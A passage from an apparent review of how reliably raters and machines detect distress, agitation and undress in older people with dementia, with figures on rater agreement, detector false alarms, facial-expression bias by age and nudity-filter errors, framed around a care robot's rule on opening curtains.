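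These comparisons leave out the resident's own view. *Inter-rater agreement of the Quality of Life-Alzheimer's Disease (QoL-AD)* (Römhild, Fleischer and colleagues, 2018) compared self-ratings by 1,330 people with dementia in eight European countries with proxy ratings, which a carer or relative gives in the person's place. Family carers rated people living at home, and professional carers rated those in institutions. The people with dementia and their carers each rated 13 aspects of the person's life as poor, fair, good or excellent.

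For mood, the kappa across 1,317 pairs was 0.11, even though this version of kappa counts near misses as partial agreement. The highest kappa was 0.26, for marriage, and the lowest was 0.02, for life as a whole. The average mood ratings were close, at 2.5 out of 4 from the people themselves and 2.3 from their carers. The carers' ratings were therefore roughly right for the group but a poor guide to any one person's answer.

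Römhild and colleagues criticise earlier studies for using correlation to measure agreement. If a daughter always rates her father's quality of life five points lower than he does, the correlation is perfect even though they never agree. It is better to examine the differences directly. The researchers decided in advance to accept a gap of up to 3 points on the 39-point range of total scores. About 95% of the differences fell between 15.7 points below the person's own rating and 8.5 points above it.

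The figure of 0.11 probably understates how well carers recognise visible distress. The carers gave their own opinion instead of guessing what the person would say, and the question was about mood in general. A carer who misjudges someone's usual mood may still notice when that person is in tears.

Hussain, Keetharuth and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing HRQoL assessment for economic evaluation in dementia populations*, compared self-ratings and proxy ratings on a different questionnaire. The kappas were:

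| | Person and family or friend | Person and care staff |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Self-care | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| Usual activities | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Pain or discomfort | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Anxiety or depression | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Care staff gave exactly the same answer as residents about the residents' anxiety or depression 56.5% of the time, compared with 43.1% for family or friends. Yet staff had a lower kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. About three-quarters of residents and a similar share of staff reported no anxiety or depression, so their answers would often have matched by chance.

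The very low kappa for self-care shows that a self-rating is not always the better one. In the care-home data, 67% of residents reported no problems with self-care, while staff rated 53% at the worst level. Staff are probably more accurate about who can wash and dress. Residents are better placed to know whether they are anxious, but dementia may affect those answers too.

Observers with the same training can agree closely about the emotions people show in their faces and voices. In the lavender trial, observers also recorded the main emotion each resident showed in each minute, choosing from pleasure, contentment, interest, anger, sadness and anxiety or fear. Their average kappa was 0.92, but nobody checked their ratings against how the residents said they felt.

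The same trial suggests that agitation is a poor sign of distress. In the 30 minutes before treatment, the residents showed their agitated behaviour for 16 or 17 minutes on average, but showed anger, sadness or anxiety for only about one. Even if they were agitated whenever they showed these emotions, they showed them for no more than about 7% of the agitated time. If the observers judged the residents' emotions correctly, a robot that treated all agitation as distress would have raised a false alarm in almost every agitated minute. Most of these residents were pacing, though, and the percentage would presumably be much higher for screaming.

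### Agitation, pain and delirium

Several behaviours on the CMAI, such as moaning, restlessness, complaints about the body, or hitting someone who moves a sore arm, can also be signs of pain. A rater who follows the manual records them as agitation whatever the cause. O'Connor and colleagues, however, included residents in their study only if nursing staff, a doctor or a psychiatrist judged that the behaviour was not mainly due to pain, physical illness, depression or psychosis.

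That judgement may often be wrong. In Hussain and colleagues' data, care staff's ratings of pain agreed with residents' own only slightly better than chance (0.16). This suggests that staff could easily mistake pain for agitation, though it doesn't show how often they do.

Delirium is sudden confusion, often due to illness or medication, and it can look much like dementia. The brain-injury checklist in Ferri and colleagues' study lists agitation as one of seven symptoms of confusion, so the same restlessness could be recorded as agitation on one form and as part of a confusional state on another. In *Gold standard assessment of delirium severity in patients with dementia* (2026), experts rated the severity of delirium in 488 patients. The odds that they disagreed were about three times as high if the patient had dementia and 2.6 times as high if the patient was in a nursing home.

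The cause of distress matters to the curtain rule because opening the curtains relieves only some kinds. Suppose a half-dressed man asks for the curtains to be opened and then, before the robot has checked his state, cries out because the robot has twisted his shoulder. He is highly distressed, so the rule's exception for high distress applies. The robot would follow the rule correctly by opening the curtains, but this would expose him to the street and do nothing for his shoulder.

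### Ratings over weeks and decisions in seconds

Clinicians use the CMAI and the NPI to plan care and test treatments, and looking back over two weeks or a month suits those purposes. But a robot applying the curtain rule needs to detect whether someone is highly distressed now.

A resident who screams six times a day for two minutes each time would score 6 out of 7 for screaming, but she would not be screaming for about 99% of her waking hours. If a developer used that score to label all her recordings "agitated", nearly all of the labelled moments would show her not screaming. Even in the lavender trial, where residents were selected for frequent agitation and observed when staff expected it, the behaviour was absent in almost half of the minutes.

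Ratings over weeks can still suggest how often to expect distress in a particular person, which is a rough guide to the base rate. But two careful carers can give different ratings because Cohen-Mansfield asks them to rate only what they see and hear on their own shift, and a resident may be calm all morning and frightened every evening.

### How label error limits measured accuracy

Errors in the labels put a limit on how accurate a detector can appear to be. Suppose two raters classify the same people as distressed or calm, and half of the people really are distressed. Each rater is right with probability *p*, whichever group the person belongs to, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

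agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

If the two raters agree in 80% of cases, each is right with probability *p* = (1 + √0.6)/2, or about 89% of the time. A perfect detector would also score about 89% against either rater, because each of the rater's mistakes would count as a mistake by the detector. A detector that was right 90% of the time would score only about 81% if its errors were independent of the rater's.

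With these assumptions, kappa equals (2*p* − 1)², which gives the following limits:

| Kappa | Raters agree | Each rater is right, and a perfect detector scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 99% | 99.5% |
| 0.90 | 95% | 97% |
| 0.60 | 80% | 89% |
| 0.30 | 65% | 77% |
| 0.10 | 55% | 66% |

The table does not apply directly to the studies above. For example, nearly all the patients in Ferri and colleagues' study were agitated, and a resident and a carer are not equally good judges of the resident's mood.

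Label error distorts results more when distress is rare. Suppose that only 50 of 1,000 people are distressed and that the rater is again right 89% of the time. The rater correctly labels about 44 of the 50 as distressed, but also mislabels about 107 calm people as distressed. A perfect detector would flag only 44 of the 151 people labelled distressed, so it would seem to miss 71% of them.

If raters share a mistaken belief, such as that pacing always means distress, they will agree on some labels that are wrong. A detector trained on those labels may learn the same mistake and score well above 89% by repeating it. A high score against human labels is therefore not enough to show that a detector recognises distress.

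The calculation also assumes that every case has a right answer, which may not be true of a vague condition such as "highly distressed".

### Training, narrower definitions and expert panels

O'Connor and colleagues reached agreement of 0.98 by training their observers and giving them one clearly defined behaviour to look for. But a narrower definition may no longer cover what the rule is about, because observers can agree almost perfectly that a man is pacing without knowing whether he is distressed.

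Another option is to combine several judgements. If three raters are each right 89% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 96% of the time, so a perfect detector would score about 96% against the majority label. The gain is smaller if the raters tend to make the same mistakes.

The 2026 delirium study provides some of the best evidence that a panel can rate patients consistently. Clinical assessors tested each patient, and a separate panel of experts read their reports and independently rated the severity of delirium from 0 to 10. The experts' ratings met the study's standard for agreement in 80% of cases. They discussed the rest and rated them again until they reached consensus. Kappa rose from 0.86 to 0.90, although the abstract gives a confidence interval of 0.78 to 0.82 for the first figure, which is impossible because it excludes 0.86.

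The experts agreed strongly about a difficult condition, even before the discussion. But they all worked from the same written reports, so the figures do not show whether two assessors would have noticed the same things at the bedside. The second kappa is also high partly because the panel kept going until its members agreed.

A developer could use a similar panel to label recordings of people getting dressed. This would make the detector's test scores more trustworthy, but the panel might still agree and be wrong about how someone feels. Asking the person as well would help, and Römhild and colleagues recommend self-ratings whenever possible. But many people with dementia can't manage a full questionnaire. In the care-home trial that Hussain and colleagues analysed, only about 35% of the residents' own questionnaires were complete, compared with 77% of those from staff. More residents might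 be able to answer a single question, such as "Are you upset?"

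## Accuracy tests of machines that detect distress and agitation

A distress detector converts a recording into a number and compares that number with a threshold. Developers have built detectors for faces, voices, body movement and wristband signals. Few tests measure distress itself. Tests on people with dementia mostly measure agitation, because that is what care staff record, and tests on faces and voices mostly measure named emotions such as sadness and anger.

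### From a recording to a yes or no

The software first cuts the recording into pieces. It takes the part of a video frame that shows the face, and usually one minute of wristband data at a time. It then describes each piece with numbers called features. A minute of wristband data might give the average pulse, the variation in arm movement and the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating. A second of speech gives pitch and loudness. Video software can reduce a person to a stick figure and measure the distances and angles between joints. Neural networks can also learn their own features from raw images or sound.

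Developers fit a classifier to labelled examples, and it combines the features into a score. A facial-expression model usually scores each of seven classes: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral. Distress is not among them, so someone has to decide which classes count as distress.

A detector's threshold turns its score into a yes or no. A lower threshold catches more distress but causes more false alarms. Sensitivity is the share of moments of distress or agitation that the detector reports. Specificity is the share of other moments that it does not flag, so the false-alarm rate is 100% minus the specificity. Many papers also give the area under the curve (AUC), which summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen agitated moment scores higher than a randomly chosen calm one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

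Papers report accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, more than any other figure, but it means little when agitation is rare. *Benchmarking Early Agitation Prediction in Community-Dwelling People with Dementia* (Abedi, Chu and Khan, 2025) compared many classifiers on data from people's homes. One classifier labelled every case "no agitation", so it detected no episodes, but its accuracy was 98.75% because agitation was so rare in the data.

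If developers test a detector on the same people they trained it on, they learn only how it may perform for those people. To learn how it would perform for a new user, they have to test it on people whose data they kept out of training entirely.

### Older faces

Wang (2026), in *Faces or Models?*, tested five publicly available facial-expression models on 2,052 studio photographs of 171 adults. Each person had posed a neutral face and five emotions, and the expression they were asked to pose served as the label. The developers had trained the models on one of two collections of internet photographs, AffectNet or RAF-DB. All five were less accurate on older faces:

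| Model | Training photographs | Accuracy, ages 19–31 | Accuracy, ages 69–80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QCS | AffectNet | 92.0% | 78.2% |
| POSTER++ | AffectNet | 89.2% | 77.5% |
| QCS | RAF-DB | 77.7% | 62.6% |
| POSTER++ | RAF-DB | 74.3% | 60.7% |
| NLA | RAF-DB | 61.5% | 46.8% |

These averages hide how often the two best models misread older neutral faces. The models recognised over 90% of young neutral faces but only about 31% of older ones, and classified about 62% of those as sad or angry. A robot that used either model and treated sadness and anger as distress would raise a false alarm for about six in ten calm older users with a resting face. Under the curtain rule, it would open the curtains on most of the calm, undressed older people whom the undress defeater is meant to protect.

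Human raters also found older faces harder to read, recognising 85% of the expressions on young faces and 76% of those on older ones. But this explains only part of the models' errors, because the AffectNet models misclassified 56% of the older neutral faces that at least nine in ten raters had recognised as neutral.

The RAF-DB models, by contrast, did reasonably well on older people's neutral faces but missed much of their fear, disgust and anger. The models' accuracy on fearful faces was 37 points lower for older people than for young ones, while human raters' accuracy was only 2 points lower. A robot using one of these models would be more likely to refuse a frightened user.

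*Deep Learning-Based Facial Expression Recognition for the Elderly* (2025), a systematic review, describes a 2021 test in which four commercial systems all did worst on older adults. When the systems labelled a face angry or neutral, they were less often correct if the person was older. One possible cause is that older people move their faces differently. *Bridging the gap in FER* (2025) cites research in which older adults used their lower-face muscles more than younger adults did.

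Wang also found a partial remedy. She kept each model's learned features and refitted only its final layer, which turns the features into an answer, using photographs of 36 older people. The better AffectNet model then recognised 93.9% of expressions on other older faces, and each model's accuracy on older faces was at most about 4 points below its accuracy on young ones. However, refitting the same layer on 36 young people also raised that model's accuracy on older faces, from 78.2% to 87.8%. Much of the gain seems to come from adapting the model to this set of studio photographs (and from dropping "surprise", which nobody posed), so it might not carry over to a bedroom.

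Cropping can affect accuracy more than the user's age does. When Wang left a wider margin around each face, the three RAF-DB models lost between 26 and 44 points of accuracy on young faces, and two of them no longer recognised happiness at all. A robot's camera films a moving person from changing angles, so its crops will vary.

Wang's photographs do not include faces altered by illness. Parkinson's disease, for example, often reduces facial movement, and a stroke can weaken one side of the face. A developer would need a separate test for people with each condition.

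### Older voices

Detection from speech has been tested much less on older people, and there seems to be no comparison by age as detailed as Wang's. *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers* (2025) reports considerably lower performance for women than for men in two sets of recordings, probably because the training data contained more men. Most care-home residents are women, so this gap is worrying even apart from any effect of age.

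In *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?* (2025), teenagers and adults acted out emotions for a speech-emotion system and then discussed it. Some of the teenagers described older people's speech as monotonous, while others thought age made no difference. These are opinions rather than measurements, but a system trained on lively young voices could easily miss distress in an older person's flat voice.

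Vocal behaviour may be easier to detect than feelings. Abedi and colleagues describe an earlier system by Salekin and colleagues that analysed sounds and words to identify types of verbal agitation. Shouting and cursing are fairly easy to detect, but a person whimpering quietly inside a half-removed jumper would be harder to detect.

### Wristbands, home sensors and cameras

Some of the highest published accuracy figures for detecting agitation come from a psychiatric hospital in Ontario. In *Multimodal Detection of Agitation in People With Dementia in Clinical Settings*, Badawi, Elmoghazy and colleagues (2025) recorded ten inpatients there using wristbands and cameras in the common areas. Two larger British datasets come from people's homes. Abedi and colleagues used motion sensors and readings such as blood pressure from 56 people to predict agitation in the next six-hour period. In *An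 interpretable machine learning tool for in-home monitoring of agitation episodes*, Bafaloukou, Schalkamp and colleagues (2025) used motion, light, temperature and sleep sensors to judge whether each of 63 people had been agitated at any time in the past eight days.

| Test | Source of labels | Tested on unseen people? | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badawi and colleagues, wristband | Staff notes and video | No | 96–99% | Not reported |
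| Abedi and colleagues, weighted logistic regression | Clinician-verified events | Yes | 84% | 12% |
| Bafaloukou and colleagues | Weekly reports from carers or participants | Yes | 71% | 25% |

The tasks differ too much to rank directly, but the hospital test was much easier. Badawi and colleagues trained a separate wristband model for each patient and randomly assigned 70% of the data to training and 30% to testing. Each patient had only about six episodes, which lasted from 2 to 23 minutes. If minutes 4 and 6 of an episode are in the training data, minute 5 is easy to recognise.

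The problem is worse for their video detector, which reached 95% accuracy. It analyses 30-second windows that start one second apart, so neighbouring windows share 29 seconds of footage. With a random 70/30 split, about 91% of test windows have at least one immediate neighbour in the training data (1 − 0.3²). The team also trained models on all ten patients together. The best reached 99% accuracy, but its training data also included every patient. To estimate accuracy for a new patient, the team would have had to train on nine patients and test on the tenth, repeating this for each patient.

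The same study reports that the system predicted agitation at least six minutes ahead in every patient. The researchers got this figure by looking at the signals before known episodes and marking by hand where the pattern changed. This suggests that there may be warning signs, but it does not show how often similar changes occur when no episode follows.

The cameras covered only common areas, with sound switched off, but a dressing robot would usually work in a bedroom or bathroom. The two video models took about 15 and 30 seconds to respond. In Getir Yaman and colleagues' version of the curtain rule, the robot has 30 seconds to refuse a request, so the slower model would use all of that time.

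Badawi, Elmoghazy and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Self-Training and Variational Autoencoder for Agitation Detection in People with Dementia*, had earlier reported 90.16% accuracy with wristband data from 14 patients, only five of whom had labelled recordings. The labelled data contained 18,804 normal minutes and 1,475 agitated ones, so a program that always answered "normal" would be right for 92.7% of them. However, the paper's mention of balanced metrics suggests that the 90.16% figure gives both classes equal weight, in which case the same program would score only 50%.

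*Detecting Agitation Before Behavioral Escalation in Autistic Youth Through Multimodal Wearable Sensing* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.724 across 15 participants at the moment clinicians marked as the start of agitation. The detector did better than chance for 13 of them. For one of the other two, the whole confidence interval was below chance. A detector with a respectable average can therefore be useless for a particular person.

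Bono, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal sensing and machine learning for continuous monitoring of agitation in dementia*, monitored 42 patients for at least a week each and call their database the largest of its kind. They write that no robust way to detect agitation currently exists. That seems fair, because few of the high accuracy figures come from tests on people whose data was not used in training.

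### Expected false alarms per day

Abedi and colleagues' result is among the stronger ones because the classifier had no data from the person it was tested on. It also comes with enough detail to calculate a false-alarm count. The data cover 2,803 days, each with four six-hour periods, and 135 of the periods contained agitation. Ignoring gaps in the data:

- Periods in total: 2,803 × 4 = 11,212
- Periods without agitation: 11,212 − 135 = 11,077
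- False alarms: 11,077 × 12.45% ≈ 1,379, or 0.49 per person per day
- Correct alarms: 135 × 83.7% ≈ 113, or one per person every 25 days

Only 113 of 1,492 alarms would be correct, a predictive value of about 8%, mainly because only 1.2% of the periods contained agitation. Each person would have a false alarm about every two days, so 30 such people would have about 15 false alarms and one correct alarm a day.

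A robot that helps with dressing needs a judgement about the present minute, which gives it many more chances to be wrong. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1% per minute. This is a generous reading of the best hospital results, which do not include a false-alarm rate. Over 16 waking hours, or 960 minutes, the outcome depends on who wears the device:

| | Agitated minutes per day | Correct reports | False reports | Predictive value |
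|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital patients | 70 | 69 | 9 | 89% |
| People at home | 0.7 | 0.7 | 10 | 7% |

The hospital row uses the share of agitated minutes in Badawi and colleagues' 2024 data. The home row uses Abedi and colleagues' 135 episodes, with an assumed length of 15 minutes each. Both rows use the same detector.

These false reports would affect the curtain rule only when they coincide with a request for open curtains. The illustrative rates used earlier for that rule, 20% misses and 10% false alarms, are close to Abedi and colleagues' 16% and 12%. But their rates are for forecasts of a six-hour period, and nobody seems to have measured error rates for detecting that someone is partly dressed.

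### Acted scenes and everyday recordings

Tests on posed expressions probably overstate a detector's accuracy on real distress, because actors and volunteers usually try to make their expressions recognisable. People in distress have no such aim, and they may be turned away from the camera or trying to hide their distress.

Evidence from less staged recordings is similar. *Experimenting with Affective Computing Models in Video Interviews with Spanish-speaking Older Adults* (2025) applied existing models for facial emotion, smiles and the sentiment of words to interviews with older people. It reports several difficulties and notes that current models often fail to generalise to this age group. A direct test would compare the same older people when they pose sadness and when they feel it, but such data are hard to collect ethically.

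Research on epileptic seizures shows more clearly how a detector performs outside the clinic. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* describes a smartwatch algorithm that its developers froze before testing. It detected all 19 convulsive seizures in hospital monitoring units and all 10 in everyday life. But its predictive value fell from 68% in hospital to 22% in everyday life, and false alarms rose from 0.05 to 0.13 a day. Convulsive seizures are much more distinctive than distress, so a distress detector might well perform worse.

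Developers can also show a video to a general-purpose AI model and ask what is happening. *DementiaCare-Bench* (Sheikholeslami, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 such models on 94 clips from carer-training videos in which actors played people with dementia. The researchers used AI models to write and check 2,023 multiple-choice questions about the clips, and showed the tested models each clip as still frames.

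The best model answered 85.1% of the questions correctly with video frames and 84.8% without them. Models could answer about half of the questions from their general knowledge of dementia care, and could also use clues in the wording. One leading open model scored 50%, the same as guessing, when it had to judge without frames whether the carer in a particular clip had responded well.

The models did use the frames when a question required them. On one subset of such questions, the same open model scored 21% without frames and 74% with eight. Accuracy on questions about the order of events was still about 17 points lower on average than on other questions. Order can be crucial in dressing. Sheikholeslami and colleagues give the example of a person who pushes a carer's hand away. The push is probably a startled reaction if the carer had just reached for the person's arm without warning, but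 pain is more likely if nothing came before it.

The test covered 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Stronger models have appeared since and may do better. The test did not measure how often a model reports distress in a calm person. Anyone who wants to use a general model in a care robot would need that figure, preferably from real residents.

### The dispute over reading emotion from faces

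Detecting distress or agitation from a face assumes that the face shows it. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues challenged that assumption in a 2019 review of the research. They accept that facial movements can carry meaning but conclude, as quoted in an ACLU article, that expressions such as scowls and smiles are not "fingerprints" that identify particular emotions across contexts, people and cultures.

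The argument covers both kinds of detector error, misses and false alarms. People often feel an emotion without making the expected face. An angry person may smile, cry or show nothing instead of scowling, so a scowl detector will miss much of the anger. People also make the face without feeling the emotion. Barrett notes that people also scowl when they are confused, concentrating or have gas, and each of these would cause a false alarm. These errors would remain even if the software measured every muscle perfectly. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Emotion-Detection Applications Built on Outdated Science, Report Warns* (2019), Barrett and her co-authors likewise say that software may detect facial movements but does not detect what they mean psychologically.

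Later work by Barrett's group supports this. Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements–and neither can AI* describes a study of photographs of professional actors portraying emotions. The actors made a variety of faces for the same emotion, and similar faces did not reliably go with the same emotion. If even actors trying to show anger do it differently, a single template for anger is unlikely to work for everyone.

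Some of Wang's results show a different kind of failure, in which the model misreads the expression itself. An example is classifying a posed face as angry when nine in ten people recognise it as neutral. Refitting the model can correct this kind of error but not the errors that Barrett and her colleagues describe, because Wang's labels record what people posed, not what they felt.

Machines that detect agitation don't have to rely on the face alone. Elmoghazy, Elgazzar and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Video‐Based Skeletal and Wearable Physiological Data for Early Detection of Agitation*, reported 98% accuracy from body movement and wristband data together, compared with 94% from video alone and 91% from the wristband alone. The gain is encouraging, but the study had only five patients. Their ages and recording times suggest that they were also in Badawi and colleagues' 2025 study, so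 its result is probably not independent evidence.

Context can also help, as Barrett's argument would predict. Abedi and colleagues improved their predictions by adding the time of day and whether the person was already agitated. Over half of the episodes had occurred between noon and 6 p.m. Their best AUC rose to 0.972, but in a test where data from the same person could appear in both the training and test sets.

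A second signal helps only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the first. Struggling with a tight sleeve can raise the pulse, make the skin sweat and produce a grimace, so three sensors could all wrongly indicate distress.

If people differ in how they show distress, a detector could be trained to recognize one person's signs. Iaboni and colleagues tried this with wristbands on 17 care-unit residents. According to *Data-Driven Virtual Reality Environment Recommendation for Long-Term Care Residents*, the person-specific models had a median AUC of 0.87, and the most useful features varied considerably between residents. Badawi and colleagues found similar variation in 2025. Skin conductance was the best clue for one patient, arm movement and temperature for another, and temperature for a third. Each patient had only about six episodes, so some of this variation may be due to chance.

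*Digital biomarkers for early agitation detection in dementia*, a 2026 review, finds the evidence for personal models promising but preliminary. In Badawi and colleagues' study, one type of classifier averaged 95% accuracy with personal models and 85% with a shared one, while another did slightly better with a shared model.

Training a personal model also requires examples of that person in distress. In Abedi and colleagues' data, 29 of the 56 people had no recorded agitation during monitoring, which lasted 49 days on average. A developer could not have trained a personal agitation detector for any of them. Bafaloukou and colleagues partly avoided this problem by measuring how far each week departed from the person's own normal pattern. This method requires plenty of ordinary data from the person but no labelled episodes, so they could test the classifier on people whose labels it had never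 used.

The best response to Barrett's objection may be to detect behaviour instead of inferring feelings. The objection does not apply to whether someone is shouting or has pushed the robot's arm away, because these are facts about what the person is doing. The agitation detectors already take this approach.

The curtain rule depends on whether the user is distressed, but O'Connor and colleagues' lavender trial suggests that agitation is a poor sign of distress. Stakeholders could change the rule to match what the detector measures, for example to "unless the user is shouting or pushing the robot away". The robot might then be able to follow the rule, but a frightened user who kept still would lose the protection of the distress defeater.

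### Whether the scores are calibrated

A designer may want the robot to act differently when the detector gives a 55% chance of distress than when it gives 95%. This works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 80% of the cases scored at 80% are cases of distress. A high AUC does not guarantee calibration, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores and would stay the same if every score were halved.

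Wang tested facial-expression models and found that the three trained on RAF-DB were poorly calibrated, and more so for older people. Their average gap between confidence and accuracy was 10 to 20 percentage points for young faces and 18 to 33 for older ones. For the two trained on AffectNet, the gap was 3 to 6 points at every age.

Even the AffectNet scores need another check before they are trusted in a care home. Only one in six of Wang's photographs showed a neutral face, and older neutral faces were the ones these models got wrong. Suppose a resident's face is neutral 90% of the time and sad or angry 10% of the time. Even if the model recognised every sad or angry moment, it would also label 62% of the neutral ones sad or angry, so only about 15% of its reports of sadness or anger would be right (10 ÷ (10 + 0.62 × 90)). Confidence scores that matched the model's accuracy on the photographs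 would be far too high for this resident.

Calibration figures are rarer for agitation. Abedi and colleagues report AUC, sensitivity and specificity, none of which measures calibration. They also gave agitated periods extra weight in training so that the classifier would not label every period calm, which distorts its scores. If the weights fully balanced the two groups, each agitated period counted about 82 times as much as a calm one. A score of 50% would then correspond to about a 1% chance of agitation. Such scores are fine for ranking periods, but a robot should not treat them as probabilities.

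Bafaloukou and colleagues did check calibration and describe the results as robust. Yet their scores also depend on the mixture of weeks in the study, where 242 of 512 labelled weeks (47%) contained agitation. For a different base rate, one can correct a calibrated score by converting probabilities to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*):

new odds = old odds × (odds of the new base rate ÷ odds of the old base rate)

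The system gives a red alert for scores above about 78%, which is equivalent to odds of 3.6. If only 20% of weeks contained agitation, the corrected odds would be 3.6 × (0.25 ÷ 0.90), or about 1, so a score of 78% would mean about a 50% chance of agitation. This correction assumes that agitated and calm weeks produce the same sensor patterns in both settings.

The same team used the scores to leave some weeks unclassified. Weeks scoring between about 32% and 78% are marked amber instead. Excluding them raised sensitivity from 71% to 76% and specificity from 75% to 90%, because they are the hardest cases. The criteria for setting the thresholds would have allowed up to 60% of weeks to be amber. Sheikholeslami and colleagues tried something similar with video. They trained a model to report insufficient visual evidence when the frames came from an unrelated clip, and its accuracy on questions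 about the order of events also improved, from 73% to 86% with 32 frames.

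## Accuracy tests of machines that judge undress and consent

Undress should be easier to detect than distress, because whether someone has clothes on is a plainer fact. However, most nudity detectors are built to keep pornography out of websites and image collections. Their developers test them on internet photographs or AI-generated pictures, not on older people who are partly dressed.

### Filters for internet pictures

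Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, ran three of these filters on ordinary photographs with no explicit content ("NSFW" means "not safe for work"). Every picture that a filter flagged was therefore a false alarm. On the harder of their two photo collections, the false-alarm rates were:

| Filter | Women | Men | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Aged 65 or over |
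|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0% |
| CLIP-classifier | 18.5% | 0.7% | 8.4% | 1.9% | 0% |
| CLIP-distance | 5.5% | 4.1% | 5.2% | 1.6% | 5.8% |

Most of the women in the flagged pictures were playing sport, eating or posing for the camera. The researchers checked which parts of a picture had influenced the filters, and often it was a woman's face. In one picture, a woman's face influenced CLIP-classifier most, although a man wearing much less was right beside her. In tests on paintings reported in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024), two of three filters also gave significantly more false alarms for female figures than for male ones.

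If a robot used CLIP-classifier for the curtain rule and the illustrative distress detector, which gives false alarms for 10% of calm people, it would wrongly refuse about 17% of requests from dressed, calm women and 0.6% of those from men. It would also tell each woman it wrongly refused that she was undressed.

The figures for older people look better, but they come from only 223 pictures. Even with no false alarms in 223, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 1.3%. A filter could also raise few false alarms on older people because its training pictures contained few naked older people, in which case it might miss them when they are undressed. Leu and colleagues did not measure how often the filters missed nudity, because they had no reliable set of labelled nude pictures and had ethical concerns about downloading and keeping such material.

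"Safe for work" also doesn't mean "dressed". The supposedly safe pictures included babies in nappies and bare-chested men. A bare-chested man might well want his curtains closed, so a filter that correctly passes his picture could still be wrong for the curtain rule.

### How often nudity detectors miss

The best figures on how often detectors miss nudity come from research on stopping image generators from producing nudes. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) describes a test of one detector on collections of pictures the researchers chose because the nudity was easy to recognise. The detector still had missed-detection rates of 21% and 25% on two of the collections. These rates appear to count body parts, so the detector may have missed a smaller share of whole pictures.

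*VisualErase* (2026) uses a stricter test, which counts a picture as nude only if it shows recognisable explicit anatomy. On a labelled set, this test found 15 of 19 nude pictures and raised no false alarms on the other 64. A robot with the same 21% miss rate would open the curtains on about 29% of calm, undressed users, twice the 14.5% calculated earlier for a 5% miss rate.

The stricter test also counts a picture as not nude if clothing, cropping or an object hides the anatomy. That makes sense for a picture, because the detector analyses the same image the viewer sees. But in a bedroom, the robot's own arm or a half-raised shirt may block its camera while the user is fully visible through the window.

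Error rates for NudeNet, a widely used nudity detector, are hard to interpret without knowing the threshold used. The *VisualErase* researchers ran it at a threshold of 0.45 and found many false alarms. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) sets the threshold at 0.8 to reduce them, but the higher setting will also miss more nudity.

Labelling problems also affect tests of general-purpose vision models. In *ReVision* (2026), three models flagged 59%, 74% and 98% of a set of pictures that an image generator had produced from requests for nudity. But many of the pictures requested as male nudes showed men who were clothed or only partly undressed. The test counted flags on those pictures as correct, so the 98% may partly reflect false alarms.

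### Robots that look away

A few groups have built robots to recognise private moments at home. *Detection of privacy-sensitive situations for social robots in smart homes* (2016) proposed a robot that detects nakedness and turns away. The robot used one neural network to check whether anyone was there and another to judge whether the situation was private.

A later robot, described in *Convolutional Neural Network-Based Embarrassing Situation Detection under Camera for Social Robot*, sorts camera images into six household situations, including showering. It classified 907 of 960 test images correctly (94%). Showers were among the harder situations. The robot recognised 36 of 40 shower images when it had seen both the person and the room in training, and 34 of 40 when either was new. Some errors may have been harmless, since the robot still turns away if it mistakes a shower for another private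 situation. In three of the test sets, it recognised all 120 images of people doing nothing private.

Those are good results for a small system, but the task is easier than the one in the curtain rule. A system can recognize a shower from the tiles, water and shower head, whereas an undressed person beside a bedroom window may differ from a dressed person only in clothing.

Irisawa, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Latency Privacy-Aware Robot Behavior guided by Automatically Generated Text Datasets*, had a language model write short descriptions of private and public scenes, such as "changing clothes", and score each one for privacy from 0 to 10, to avoid using private images for training. Their robot finds the descriptions that best match its camera image and looks away if the resulting score is above 5.

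The method was tested on 150 images from the robot's camera, half of them private. Its average F1 score for the two classes was 0.68, where F1 combines the share of cases found with the share of reports that are correct. Random guessing would score about 0.5. GPT-4o mini scored 0.64 when it reasoned before answering, and it took over three seconds per image, while the method took less than a tenth of a second. A current model would probably be more accurate.

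The score covers phone screens, computer screens and yawning as well as changing clothes, so it does not give an error rate for undress. The F1 score fell to 0.38 when the researchers used only the descriptions' scores for physical exposure and vulnerability, and was 0.69 when they used only the scores for social norms and embarrassment. The system seems better at recognising embarrassing scenes than bare bodies. The test also probably left out borderline images, because an image got a label only if at least four of five people agreed on it.

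### People who are partly dressed

Burleson, Lozano and colleagues (2018), in *An Assistive Technology System that Provides Personalized Dressing Support*, tested DRESS, a system that guides people with dementia through putting on a shirt and trousers. It recognises printed markers on the clothes. If the camera detects markers from one side of a garment but not the other for more than five seconds, the system reports partial dressing.

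Eleven healthy adults with an average age of 25 acted out correct dressing and common mistakes. The system missed 4 of 388 expected detections of a first or second arm or leg going into a garment. But when people had put the clothes on correctly, it failed to confirm this in 10 of 22 trials with the shirt and 5 of 22 with the trousers. Folds in the cloth and people adjusting their hair hid markers, and some people stood too far from the camera.

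The system also had difficulty recognising partial dressing. It missed a half-worn shirt in five trials, and in several others it reported one when people had both arms in and were only adjusting the front. It did not reliably recognise half-worn trousers either, but it never reported them as fully on.

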